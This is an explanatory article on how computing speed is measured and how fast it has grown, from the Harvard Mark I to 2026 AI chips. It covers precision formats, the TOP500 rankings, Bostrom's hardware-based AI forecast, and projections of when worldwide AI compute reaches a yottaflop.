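# Computing speed from today's machines to the Planck scale, and whether quantum computers would speed up machine intelligence

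## What is being counted, and why do forecasters count it?

Computing speed is the rate at which a machine carries out elementary steps, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. People who forecast artificial intelligence have long used it to predict when machines will match the human mind. They estimate how many steps per second a brain performs, extend the past growth in computer speed, and find the year when computers would reach the brain's speed. Quantum computers complicate this method because they could solve certain problems by taking fewer steps rather than by taking the same steps faster.

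The arithmetic is easy. What counts as a step is harder to pin down, and the meaning has shifted over the years.

### Operations and precision

An operation is one small piece of work that a processor does on instruction, such as comparing or adding two numbers. AI forecasters mostly count floating-point operations (FLOP). A FLOP is an addition or multiplication of two numbers in a binary version of scientific notation, where some of the bits (0s and 1s) give the number's sign, some give its size as a power of two, and the rest give its digits. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, which is a speed, like kilometres per hour. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one AI model, so it is an amount of work and is measured in FLOP rather than FLOP/s.

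Precision is the number of bits that the machine uses for each number. For about forty years, a flop meant an operation on 64-bit numbers, which carry about sixteen decimal digits. Chip designers then began using shorter numbers to save time and power. *The case for fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* describes this change. NVIDIA (2022), the largest maker of AI chips, describes an 8-bit format with one bit for the sign, four for the power of two and three for the digits. Between 1 and 2, that format has only eight values (1, 1.125, 1.25 and so on up to 1.875). A weather simulation needs 64-bit numbers because small errors pile up over millions of steps. Neural networks, the programs behind present AI, can use shorter numbers, and going from 16 bits to 8 halves the storage and doubles the speed.

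One chip therefore has several speeds, and its maker can advertise any of them. The table gives peak rates, in trillions of operations per second (teraFLOP/s), for NVIDIA's H100, announced in 2022, and Rubin, its 2026 chip two generations later. The figures come from the company's specification sheets.

| Bits per number | H100 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 34 | 33 |
| 16 | 990 | 4,000 |
| 8 | 1,979 | 17,500 |
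| 4 | none | 35,000 |
| 4, with "sparsity" | none | 50,000 |

"Sparsity" is a shortcut that skips multiplications by zero. A neural network multiplies its inputs by many weights, the numbers it acquired in training, and multiplying by a weight of zero is unnecessary. Where two weights in every group of four are zero, recent chips skip them, as Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 Specs* explains, and the manufacturer includes the skipped multiplications in the chip's stated speed. A network without that pattern of zeros gets no speedup. NVIDIA's headline figure for the H100 at 8 bits, 3,958 teraFLOP/s, assumes sparsity. The ordinary figure is half that, according to the University of Tübingen's *H100* reference page. Figures from different sources are easy to confuse because 1,979 teraFLOP/s is both the H100's 8-bit speed without sparsity and its 16-bit speed with it.

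In the Rubin column, the same chip is about 1,500 times faster on the last line than on the first. The top row shows no gain at 64 bits over two generations (the H100 even reaches 67 teraFLOP/s when its special matrix units take part), though at 8 bits the newer chip is almost nine times faster. Sometimes 64-bit speed falls from one generation to the next. NVIDIA's GB200, a rack of 72 chips, does 2,880 teraFLOP/s at 64 bits and 720,000 at 4 bits without sparsity. For its successor, the GB300, NVIDIA lists 100 and 1,080,000. The newer rack is 50% faster for AI but nearly thirty times slower for traditional scientific computing. If a growth curve starts with 64-bit machines and ends with 4-bit ones, part of its rise comes from the change of unit.

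### Prefixes and H100-equivalents

Each prefix is a thousand times the one before: giga (10^9), tera (10^12), peta (10^15), exa (10^18), zetta (10^21) and yotta (10^24). An exaflop, for example, is 10^18 FLOP/s. Zetta and yotta date from 1991, according to Metric Views' *First new SI prefixes for over 30 years* (2022). Yotta was the largest official prefix until November 2022, when an international conference added ronna (10^27) and quetta (10^30), according to BIPM's *New prefixes for the SI adopted by the General Conference* (2022).

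A prefix such as "zetta" means little unless the precision is also given. NVIDIA advertises a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips at 2 zettaflops, which is the speed at 4 bits with sparsity. The same site does 0.7 zettaflops at 8 bits and about 1.3 exaflops at 64 bits, the latter calculated by multiplying the speed of a single chip by the number of chips.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, compares different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. Its *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed without sparsity by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them come to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Multiplying H100-equivalents by 1.979 × 10^15 converts them back to operations per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026)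 estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or roughly 3.4 zettaflops of 8-bit arithmetic, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. A yottaflop at the same precision is about 505 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI chose 8 bits because the large laboratories now widely use that length. It argues that the choice seldom matters much, since speed usually rises in proportion as the numbers get shorter. This is a fair approximation for the short formats. Rubin's speed multiplied by the number of bits is 140,000 at both 4 and 8 bits, but it is about 2,100 at 64 bits, so no simple correction makes modern AI chips comparable with the older record of scientific supercomputers.

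These are all peak rates, which allow comparison between machines. A chip reaches its peak rate only if every part of it is busy all the time. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* reports that common supercomputing jobs reach 5% to 20% of the peak and AI training reaches 20% to 70%.

### One chain, one machine, all machines

"Computing speed" can mean the rate of a single chain of steps, the total rate of one machine, or the total rate of all the machines in the world. These differ by many orders of magnitude and grow at different rates.

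In a serial chain, each step needs the result of the one before. An example is squaring a number, then squaring the result, and so on a million times. A second processor can't speed this up, because it would have to start from a number the first hasn't produced yet. The chain advances at most one step per tick of the chip's clock, and an H100's clock ticks a little under two billion times a second.

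The H100's total rate is about a million times higher because the chip does many operations at once. According to Verda, a firm that rents out computing, peak speed is the number of tensor cores (units that multiply small blocks of numbers) times the clock speed times the operations per instruction. The H100 has 528 tensor cores, and each does about 2,000 8-bit operations per clock tick. This design suits multiplying two large tables of numbers, since the chip can compute the entries of the answer in any order or at the same time. Neural networks consist mostly of such multiplications.

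Another measure adds up the speed of every machine. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips in January 2026 at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, or about 3 × 10^22 8-bit operations per second. No single problem gets that rate, because the chips are spread across many buildings and belong to rival owners. The world total limits how many AI systems can run at once, but it has much less effect on how quickly any one of them could think.

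Whether a mind needs high serial speed or high total speed depends on how much of its thinking must happen one step after another. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998), an early forecast by a philosopher at Oxford, assumes that brain-like computation is so parallel that many moderately fast processors, wired together, would be enough. The brain makes this plausible. By Bostrom's figures, a connection between two nerve cells carries about a hundred signals a second, which is very slow as a serial speed, but there are hundreds of trillions of connections. Forecasters have therefore compared the brain's total rate with that of one large machine.

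### Doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially if it always takes the same time to double, called its doubling time. Ten doublings multiply it by 2^10, or 1,024, so a thousandfold increase takes about ten years if speed doubles every twelve months, and about fifteen if it doubles every eighteen.

Different meanings of "speed" give very different waits for that factor of a thousand. The performance of the individual AI chip has doubled every 2.3 years, as the title of Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, has it, which makes 23 years for a thousandfold. The record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, on Epoch AI's figures, which makes just under six years. For the whole world, Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing capacity of newly sold AI chips was doubling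 every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year, after a surge of roughly sixfold in 2023. (This last figure covers additions to the stock. If additions keep growing exponentially, the stock ends up growing at the same rate, since the old chips soon become a small part of it.)

Rising spending accounts for most of the gap between 2.3 years and nine months, because companies are buying many more chips each year as well as better ones. A forecaster who extends the faster trend relies on budgets continuing to grow as much as on chips continuing to improve.

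### The hardware argument

With these terms in place, the forecast takes a few lines.

1. A human-level mind needs R operations per second.
2. The best computers do S operations per second today, and S doubles every d years.
3. So the hardware for a human-level mind exists at the date T = today + d × log₂(R/S).
4. Once the hardware exists, the software follows before long.
5. So human-level machines arrive at T or not long after.

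Lines 1, 2 and 4 are premises, and line 3 is arithmetic. Bostrom argued in this order. He started from two estimates of the brain's computing speed, 10^14 (by the roboticist Hans Moravec) and 10^17 operations per second, and concluded that hardware this fast would arrive between 2004 and 2024. More recently, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extends a similar trend to 2030 and projects a machine with two million chips and 2 × 10^22 16-bit FLOP/s.

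Forecasters accept a wide range for R because the forecast date depends on its logarithm, as line 3 shows. If the true value is ten times higher than they thought, the date slips by a little over three doublings, which Bostrom reckoned at three to five years, as long as exponential growth continues. Rubin's advertised speeds vary by a factor of 1,500 depending on the precision of the numbers, which is equivalent to ten and a half doublings. A forecast that gives R in "operations" without stating the precision is therefore uncertain by a decade or more, in addition to any uncertainty about the brain.

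Bostrom himself qualified the assumption that computing power would keep growing. Moore's law began as an observation by Gordon Moore, of the chip maker Intel, that the number of components on a chip kept doubling. Bostrom applied it to computing power per dollar and thought it had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years. He also allowed up to a decade between the first machine of the required speed and AI researchers getting access to one.

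One of his assumptions no longer holds. He wrote that memory had kept pace with speed throughout the history of computers, at about one byte for each operation per second, so speed could serve as a measure of the whole machine. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, which is one byte for every 25,000 of its 8-bit operations per second. Moving data to the arithmetic units is now a large part of a chip's work, and FLOP/s doesn't measure it. In November 2026 Jason Li of Epoch AI introduced an index that also counts memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists 4.6-fold growth in a year in capacity for running AI agents on that index, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit arithmetic alone. The simple count understated growth in this case, but it could just as easily overstate it for other work.

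The value of R depends on how many operations the brain's work is equivalent to, and on whether the brain exploits quantum effects that a count of nerve signals would miss. The growth premise rests partly on the historical record, which goes back to the electronic machines of the 1940s, and partly on physics, which determines how long chips can improve before energy, heat and wiring stop them, and what limit any computer would face. The premise that software follows hardware depends on whether more speed makes machines more intelligent, which many critics of the argument dispute.

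Quantum computers, which use qubits instead of bits, could change R, the required number of operations. If a quantum algorithm could train or run an AI in fewer steps, R would fall and the forecast date would come sooner, even if chips got no faster. Living nerve cells in a dish call into question a different assumption, that the mind will run on hardware whose speed can be stated in FLOP/s.

The yottaflop is the nearer reference point for growth in computing speed, because yotta was the largest official prefix for three decades and the world's AI chips, counted at 8 bits, were already within a factor of about 34 of it at the start of 2026. The farther one is the Planck scale. At the Planck time, about 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds, present theories of gravity and quantum mechanics are no longer reliable together, so nobody can say what it would mean for a single chain of steps to run faster than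 about 2 × 10^43 steps per second.

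## How fast has computing speed grown since the 1940s?

The hardware argument depends on a doubling time, which forecasters estimate from about eighty years of electronic machines. The Harvard Mark I, a room-sized calculator from 1944 built with relays and rotating wheels, did about three additions a second. LineShine, the Chinese machine that led the public ranking of supercomputers in November 2026, does 2.2 × 10^18 operations a second.

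| Year | Machine | Built from | Operations per second | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1944 | Harvard Mark I | relays and wheels | 3 | 23 decimal digits |
| 1946 | ENIAC | valves | 5,000 | 10 decimal digits |
| 1964 | CDC 6600 | single transistors | 3 × 10^6 | 60 bits |
| 1976 | Cray-1 | integrated circuits | 1.6 × 10^8 | 64 bits |
| 1985 | Cray-2 | integrated circuits | 1.9 × 10^9 | 64 bits |
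| 1993 | CM-5 | about 1,000 processors | 6.0 × 10^10 | 64 bits |
| 1997 | ASCI Red | thousands of processors | 1.07 × 10^12 | 64 bits |
| 2008 | Roadrunner | processors and accelerators | 1.03 × 10^15 | 64 bits |
| 2022 | Frontier | processors and accelerators | 1.10 × 10^18 | 64 bits |
| 2026 | LineShine | processors with 304 cores each | 2.20 × 10^18 | 64 bits |

The rows don't all measure the same thing. The Mark I and ENIAC figures are for additions, which were much faster than multiplications (the Mark I took about six seconds to multiply). Figures through the Cray-2 are peak speeds, the fastest the hardware could run. Those from 1993 on are scores on LINPACK, a benchmark in which the machine solves a very large set of simultaneous linear equations. The TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the fastest supercomputers that began in 1993, ranks machines by this score rather than by peak speed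 (*Green500*, 2026).

LINPACK overstates a parallel machine's general speed because it mostly multiplies large blocks of numbers. On HPCG, a benchmark that fetches more data and does less arithmetic, LineShine reaches 22 petaflops, 1% of its LINPACK score. That is still the best HPCG result of any machine, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

The thousandfold steps came at fairly even intervals. In the table, going from the first gigaflop machine to the first teraflop machine took twelve years, reaching a petaflop took eleven more, and reaching an exaflop took another fourteen. The causes of the growth changed completely along the way.

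### What made the machines faster

A relay is a switch that an electromagnet pulls open or shut. A valve, or vacuum tube, switches a current of electrons with no moving parts. ENIAC, a valve computer that the US War Department announced in February 1946, was about a thousand times faster than the relay machines because its switches had no moving parts, according to *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011). Engineers kept improving valve computers by making the valves smaller and running them on lower currents. Heat made valves fail, so designers had a reason to save power apart from the cost of electricity.

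Transistors replaced valves around 1960. Koomey and colleagues found that from 1959 to 1961, when both valve and transistor computers were on sale, the worst machines used a hundred times as much electricity per computation as the best. Manufacturers then learned to put many transistors on one piece of silicon. In 1965 Moore observed that the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. Transistor counts doubled about every 1.8 years from 1971 to 2006. The popular version of Moore's law, that computing performance doubles every eighteen months, did not come from Moore, but it fits the history of personal computers well.

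More transistors don't by themselves explain faster ones. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by the same factor k:

- It switches k times faster.
- Its power is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × switching rate. Those change by 1/k, 1/k² and k, so the transistor uses 1/k² of the power.
- It takes up 1/k² of the area, so the heat per square millimetre stays the same.

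This is Dennard scaling. With k = 1.4, a chip of the same size holds twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, without producing more heat. Potential performance therefore rises 2.8-fold each time the transistor count doubles. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) reports that between 1982 and 2001, computer performance grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law would indicate. Dennard scaling probably explains much of that gap.

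The scheme broke down when voltages could not fall much further, because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. If the voltage stays fixed and the switching rate still rises by k, each transistor uses as much power as before, but k² times as many fit in the same area, so that area produces k² times as much heat. Chipmakers stopped raising the clock rate to avoid this extra heat.

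Sources date the breakdown differently depending on what they measure. Energy efficiency slowed from about 2000, clock rates stalled around 2005, and performance growth on the TOP500 list of supercomputers tailed off in 2008. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* attributes the TOP500 slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling. Supercomputers probably slowed later because their builders could keep adding processors after each one had stopped getting much faster.

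From then on, growth came from doing more operations at once. *Calculating the Potential of Computing Efficiency* reports that the move to several cores (complete processors) on each chip did not restore the old rate of growth. LineShine's clock ticks 1.55 billion times a second, 155 times as fast as the CDC 6600's ten million, but LineShine does about 7 × 10^11 times as many operations per second. The remaining factor, nearly five billion, comes from working in parallel. LineShine has 13.8 million cores, and each finishes about a hundred operations per tick.

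Lower precision is the other modern source of speed, and LINPACK does not measure it. Lux, an American supercomputer new to the November 2026 TOP500 list, does 317 petaflops at 64 bits, 20 exaflops at 8 bits and 40 exaflops at 4 bits, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). LineShine, which has no accelerators for low-precision arithmetic, runs only 3.6 times faster on a benchmark that allows mixed precision. It ranks fourth on that benchmark, as TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports, so which computer counts as the fastest depends on the precision used.

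### The slowing of the TOP500

Figures in Nordhaus put the leading machine's speed at 59.7 gigaflops in June 1993 and 280,600 gigaflops in November 2006, a doubling every 13 months. Over the next twenty years, up to LineShine, the leading speed doubled every 18 or 19 months. The latest doubling, from Frontier's first score to LineShine's, took more than four years.

The rest of the list has grown even more slowly. TOP500 (2020) already reported a flattening curve when the 500 machines together reached 2.43 exaflops. By November 2026 the total was 19.57 exaflops, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), so it had doubled every two years. The minimum speed needed to make the list rose from 1.32 to 2.857 petaflops over the same six years, which means it took more than five years to double.

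Technology only partly explains this. In the November 2026 Top500 list, 27 of the 500 machines were new, the fewest ever. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) attributes this to AI companies buying up chips and memory. Submission is voluntary, and most of those companies' machines never appear on the list.

AI supercomputers can have a higher peak speed than the official leader of the TOP500, even in 64-bit arithmetic, which the list uses for its ranking. Colossus, the AI supercomputer of Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 H100-class chips in March 2025. At 34 teraflops each, they had a combined peak of 6.8 exaflops. This is over twice the 2.88 exaflops that SlashGear's *The Top Supercomputer In The World Is Also The Largest* gives as the peak of El Capitan, the American machine that then led the ranking. The TOP500 is a good record of scientific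 computing over three decades, but it no longer shows which machine is the fastest on Earth.

### Reconstructions of the longer record

To go back before 1993, someone has to compare machines that never ran the same program. Nordhaus made the most careful attempt, with 253 devices from the nineteenth century to 2006. His unit is a person with pencil and paper, who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in eighty. He compared the oldest machines by addition time and the newest by standard suites of programs. One formula that bridges the two comes from Moravec, the roboticist whose brain estimate Bostrom used:

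power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8]

The numerator is roughly the amount of information one operation handles. The denominator is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication.

Errors could build up when different measures are chained together over a trillionfold range. Nordhaus checked for this by timing a 1.7-gigahertz Dell computer on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. Based on these timings, the computer was 4.7 × 10^11 times as fast as a person, close to the 4.1 × 10^11 from his chained index.

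Computing speed grew slowly before the Second World War. The best machines were between ten and a hundred times as fast as a person, and in 1909 the maker of the Burroughs calculator claimed only that it was six times as fast as a clerk. As late as 1946, the year of ENIAC, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator at addition. Nordhaus estimates from a statistical test that growth sped up in 1944, though neighbouring years fit the data nearly as well.

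After the break, growth was fast but uneven. His rates of decline in the price of computing imply that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubled about every 18 months in the decade after 1945, every three years between 1975 and 1985, and every 11 months in the decade after that. He could not explain the slow period. Official American price indexes for computers have fallen by about 20% a year since 1969, compared with 50% a year for his index. One reason is that the processor is only part of a computer's price. In late 2005, an $809 Dell contained a $218 processor. A 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, summarised by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, found that instructions per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years, which means they doubled every 20 months.

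Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, drew the best-known chart of this kind. In his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted calculations per second per 1,000 dollars for about fifty twentieth-century machines. Steady exponential growth would have made a straight line on the chart's logarithmic vertical axis, but Kurzweil's points curved upwards. He concluded that the doubling time was shrinking, with speed per dollar doubling every three years before 1950, every two years in the 1950s and early 1960s, and every year by 2001.

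There is some statistical support for the bend. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* tests six long data sets, including data on computing speed, and rejects plain exponential growth in all six, but not growth with falling doubling times. But slow exponential growth before 1944 followed by faster exponential growth would also fail a test for a single exponential. Nordhaus's growth rates by decade rise, fall and rise again, so the past bend is weak evidence that growth will keep accelerating.

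Kurzweil extrapolated that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second around 2023. Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion and does 2 × 10^20 16-bit operations per second, so $1,000 bought about 3 × 10^13 operations per second in 2025, roughly 700 times less than he expected for 2023. Counting 8-bit operations instead would only halve the gap. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) finds that the cost of computation has kept falling rapidly, but more slowly since the mid-2010s.

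The record for energy efficiency shows a similar pattern. In 2011 Koomey and colleagues combined Nordhaus's speeds with measured power use and found that computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009. They fully expected this to continue. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey later looked at the years after 2000 separately and found a doubling time of 2.6 years. The slowdown was already in the 2011 data, but fitting one line through six decades had hidden it. It greatly changes forecasts, because efficiency grows roughly a hundredfold in ten years at the old rate and about sixteenfold at the new one.

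### How much of the recent growth is money

The best data on AI machines come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which covers some 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. The 16-bit speed of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. The number of chips per machine and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year, so bigger purchases and better technology seem to have contributed equally.

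Speed grew 2.5-fold a year, but the better chips cost more. Hardware cost per machine, adjusted for inflation, grew 1.9-fold a year, so speed per dollar grew about 1.3-fold a year, doubling every two and a half years. Growth rates multiply, so their shares are calculated with logarithms. Higher spending accounts for about 70% of the growth in speed and better value for about 30%. Similarly, power use doubled every year, while speed per watt improved 1.34-fold a year.

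The figure for speed per dollar is less certain than the others. Summit, an American government machine and the leader in 2019, cost about $200 million. Six years later, Colossus was over fifty times as fast but cost about 35 times as much, so speed per dollar rose only about one and a half times, while the trend would give a fivefold gain. Governments often get discounts, which makes Summit look cheap, and the researchers expect their cost estimates to be within a factor of three of the true cost 90% of the time. If speed per dollar grew by less than the trend, the share due to spending was larger than 70%.

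Ownership shifted toward companies, whose machines' speed grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for those of governments and universities. The paper contrasts the growth of AI machines with an older estimate of 1.45-fold a year for the top of the TOP500 list, but that estimate looks too low, because the list's scores from 1993 to 2026 give nearly 1.7-fold. AI machines have still grown much faster, but the gap is smaller than the comparison suggests.

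The pace has picked up again since 2024. In Epoch AI's record of the largest AI data centre, a Google site led in August 2024 with 80,000 H100-equivalents, and a Meta site led in May 2026 with 760,000. In November 2026 the two largest sites, Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, together had 2.12 million, according to ITPro. Doubling every seven months means growing about 3.3-fold a year. If speed per dollar still improves 1.3-fold a year, budgets for the record site must be growing about 2.5-fold a year, and higher spending accounts for over three quarters of the rise.

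Construction plans suggest somewhat slower growth. The largest site that Epoch AI lists for the start of 2028 is Meta's Hyperion, at 3.7 million H100-equivalents. Growth to that size from Colossus 2's 1.1 million in mid-2026 implies a doubling time of about ten months, though companies may still announce a larger site.

### The same history at different slopes

| What doubles | Period | Doubling time in months |
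|---|---|---|
| Clock rate, typical computer | 1940s to early 2000s | 43 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2006 | 22 |
| Computing per dollar | 1969–2005 | 16 |
| Computing per kilowatt-hour | 1946–2009 | 19 |
| Computing per kilowatt-hour | after 2000 | 31 |
| Fastest machine on the TOP500, 64-bit | 1993–2026 | 16 |
| Leading AI supercomputers, 16-bit | 2019–2025 | 9 |
| The same, per watt | 2019–2025 | 28 |
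| The same, per dollar | 2019–2025 | 30 |
| Largest AI data centre, 8-bit | 2024–2026 | 7 |

The doubling time in the 64-bit row changes little with the starting point. It is 17 months instead of 16 if we start from Bostrom's figure for the fastest computer of December 1997, 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. The hardware part of his forecast also held up. He expected machines to reach his two estimates of the brain's speed, 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second, between 2004 and 2024, and the TOP500 leader passed them in 2005 and 2018.

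The rows for whole machines are the ones to use for forecasting when a well-funded company could own a machine of a given speed. Speed per dollar is the better measure for forecasting when a university could afford one, and it has recently doubled only about a quarter as often as the speed of the record data centre.

The table has no recent row for clock rate because clock rate has barely grown. The median computer in Nordhaus's sample for 2000–2006 ran at 1.8 gigahertz, and LineShine, twenty years later, runs at 1.55. Desktop processors rose from just under 4 gigahertz in 2005 to about 6. A 2026 chip is therefore little faster than a 2005 chip on steps that must run one after another, regardless of how much total computing speed has grown.

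## When would the world reach a yottaflop?

At a trade show in January 2026, Lisa Su, the head of the American chip maker AMD, said AI would soon need yottaflops of computing. AMD's *From CES 2026 to Yottaflops* (2026), a blog post about the speech, puts the world's AI computing capacity at about one zettaflop in 2022 and nearly 100 zettaflops at the start of 2026. Forecasts for five years later differ. The post's illustration gives "10+ YottaFLOPS" and its text gives "well into the tens of yottaflops", while TechRadar's *AMD CEO welcomes us to the "YottaScale era"* (2026) reports that Su spoke of up to 10 yottaflops by the end of the decade.

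AMD sells the chips in question, and the post also advertises Helios, its new rack-sized AI computer. Su was talking about what the world would need, which may be more than anyone builds. The growth rate is not extravagant, though. Going from 100 zettaflops to 10 yottaflops in five years takes 6.6 doublings, or one every nine months, which is slower than the doubling about every six months that AMD's figures for 2022 to 2026 imply.

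AMD doesn't state a precision, but an independent count narrows it down. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s, or 40 zettaflops (4 × 10^22 operations per second) at 8-bit precision. For 2022, Epoch AI's chip production data show sales of about 280,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.56 zettaflops, but leave out older chips and most of Google's. AMD's totals are 1.8 times Epoch AI's for 2022 and 2.5 times for the start of 2026.

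Counting sparsity doubles a chip's theoretical 8-bit speed, which would explain most of the gap in both years. AMD may also include chips that Epoch AI leaves out, since the post covers PCs as well as data centres. If sparsity is the main reason, AMD's yottaflop is about half a yottaflop of ordinary 8-bit arithmetic.

### Extending the world's stock of AI chips

A yottaflop at 8 bits is 505 million H100-equivalents, 25 times what manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. Reaching it would require that total to double 4.7 times, and reaching ten yottaflops would require 8.0 doublings. The dates depend on which growth rate continues.

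| Growth rate | Doubling time | One yottaflop | Ten yottaflops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold a year (total capacity since 2022) | 7 months | September 2028 | August 2030 |
| 3-fold a year (total capacity in 2025) | 7.6 months | December 2028 | January 2031 |
| 2.5-fold a year (new capacity since 2024) | 9 months | June 2029 | December 2031 |

The top rate is probably too high. Epoch AI's records start in 2022 for NVIDIA, 2023 for Google and 2024 for AMD, Amazon and Huawei. Earlier chips are missing, so the total appears to grow when each company enters the data. The period also includes the surge of 2023, which raises the average rate.

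The bottom rate in the table is for quarterly additions, so they must be summed to get the total. The stock tripled in 2025, from about 6.7 to 20 million H100-equivalents, so manufacturers added about 13 million that year. If additions grow 2.5-fold a year, they will be 33 million in 2026, 83 million in 2027 and 208 million in 2028. The total would then be 345 million at the end of 2028 and pass 505 million around the end of May 2029, within a month of the date from the table's simpler calculation.

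On the same assumption, the total at the end of 2026 would be about 53 million, or a tenth of a yottaflop. This fits Jason Li's figure, in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, of 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit capacity over a year. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth in quarterly additions has slowed further since 2024. The slowdown is not statistically significant, and it may only reflect a lull before NVIDIA's Rubin chips, which had not reached the sales data by July 2026.

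Chips are sold before they start running. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that new hardware took about three months to install, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. If the average delay is one quarter, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, and the dates in the table move three months later. If the delay is two quarters, about 12 million were running.

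Old chips also wear out or become too costly to run. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an NVIDIA AI chip at three to six years. These losses hardly matter while sales grow quickly. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year, chips more than four years old make up less than 3% of everything sold. If it grows 1.25-fold a year, they would make up 41%, and much of each year's production would go to replacing them.

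### Chips, memory and electricity

Extrapolation assumes that factories can keep up. According to a March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, high-bandwidth memory (memory chips stacked beside the processor) and advanced packaging (joining those stacks to the processor) limited AI chip production in 2025, rather than the parts that do the arithmetic. Memory now accounts for nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips, as Venkat Somala found in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A manufacturer short of memory could still raise the world's FLOP/s by adding more arithmetic units per gigabyte, but many AI tasks would gain less than the increase in FLOP/s suggests.

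Memory also limits how much China can contribute. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of NVIDIA's.

Later in the decade, the arithmetic parts could become the limit. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines that take a long time to build. *Compute Forecast*, from Europe 2031, a project that writes scenarios of Europe's future with AI, assumes about 700 of these machines by 2031. Between 2026 and 2031, they could make enough chips to draw 780 to 870 gigawatts (GW), or 390 to 430 GW if half their time went to AI chips. The project expects less, about 370 GW of AI computing by 2031, up from 30 GW at the start of 2026. Annual growth in its forecast falls from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold.

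The world could still reach a yottaflop with this much power, because computing per watt improves each year. If 30 GW corresponds to Epoch AI's 20 million H100-equivalents, and speed per watt keeps improving about 1.34-fold a year, 370 GW in 2031 would run about 1.07 billion H100-equivalents. That is 2.1 yottaflops, and the world would reach its first yottaflop around 2030. A marked slowdown would therefore delay the first yottaflop by about a year, but leave the world with about a fifth of AMD's figure of ten yottaflops.

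Electricity would be harder to supply. Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre by computing capacity, runs its 1.112 million H100-equivalents on 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's data centre records for November 2026. A yottaflop would take 454 such sites, with the computers alone drawing about 430 GW. Three more years of efficiency gains would cut that to about 180 GW. Cooling and other overheads add 20% to 50%. The 96 sites in those records have room for 15.1 GW of computers, or 19.6 GW with overheads. For comparison, New York City's demand peaks at 11 GW.

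The largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. *Europe 2031* expects Europe to be slower, with most of the capacity from a decision taken in 2026 opening only in 2030 or 2031. It suggests reusing old industrial sites in countries such as Germany and Poland, because some of these sites already have grid connections of a gigawatt or more.

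Construction plans allow a rough check on these estimates. The roughly fifty sites that Epoch AI listed in June 2026 together had about 9 million H100-equivalents, and their building schedules would bring the total to about 29 million by spring 2028. That is a doubling every twelve months, and at that rate the world would reach a yottaflop in August 2030. Actual growth will probably be faster, since a company can announce a site in 2027 and open it in 2028, or put better chips into an existing building. But for the nine-month rate to hold, companies would soon have to announce many sites for 2029.

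### Who would pay

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, Epoch AI calculated from its ownership data. Their capital spending has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that this spending would exceed the cash from their ordinary business in the third quarter of the year. After that, the companies would have to draw on savings or outside investors to keep building.

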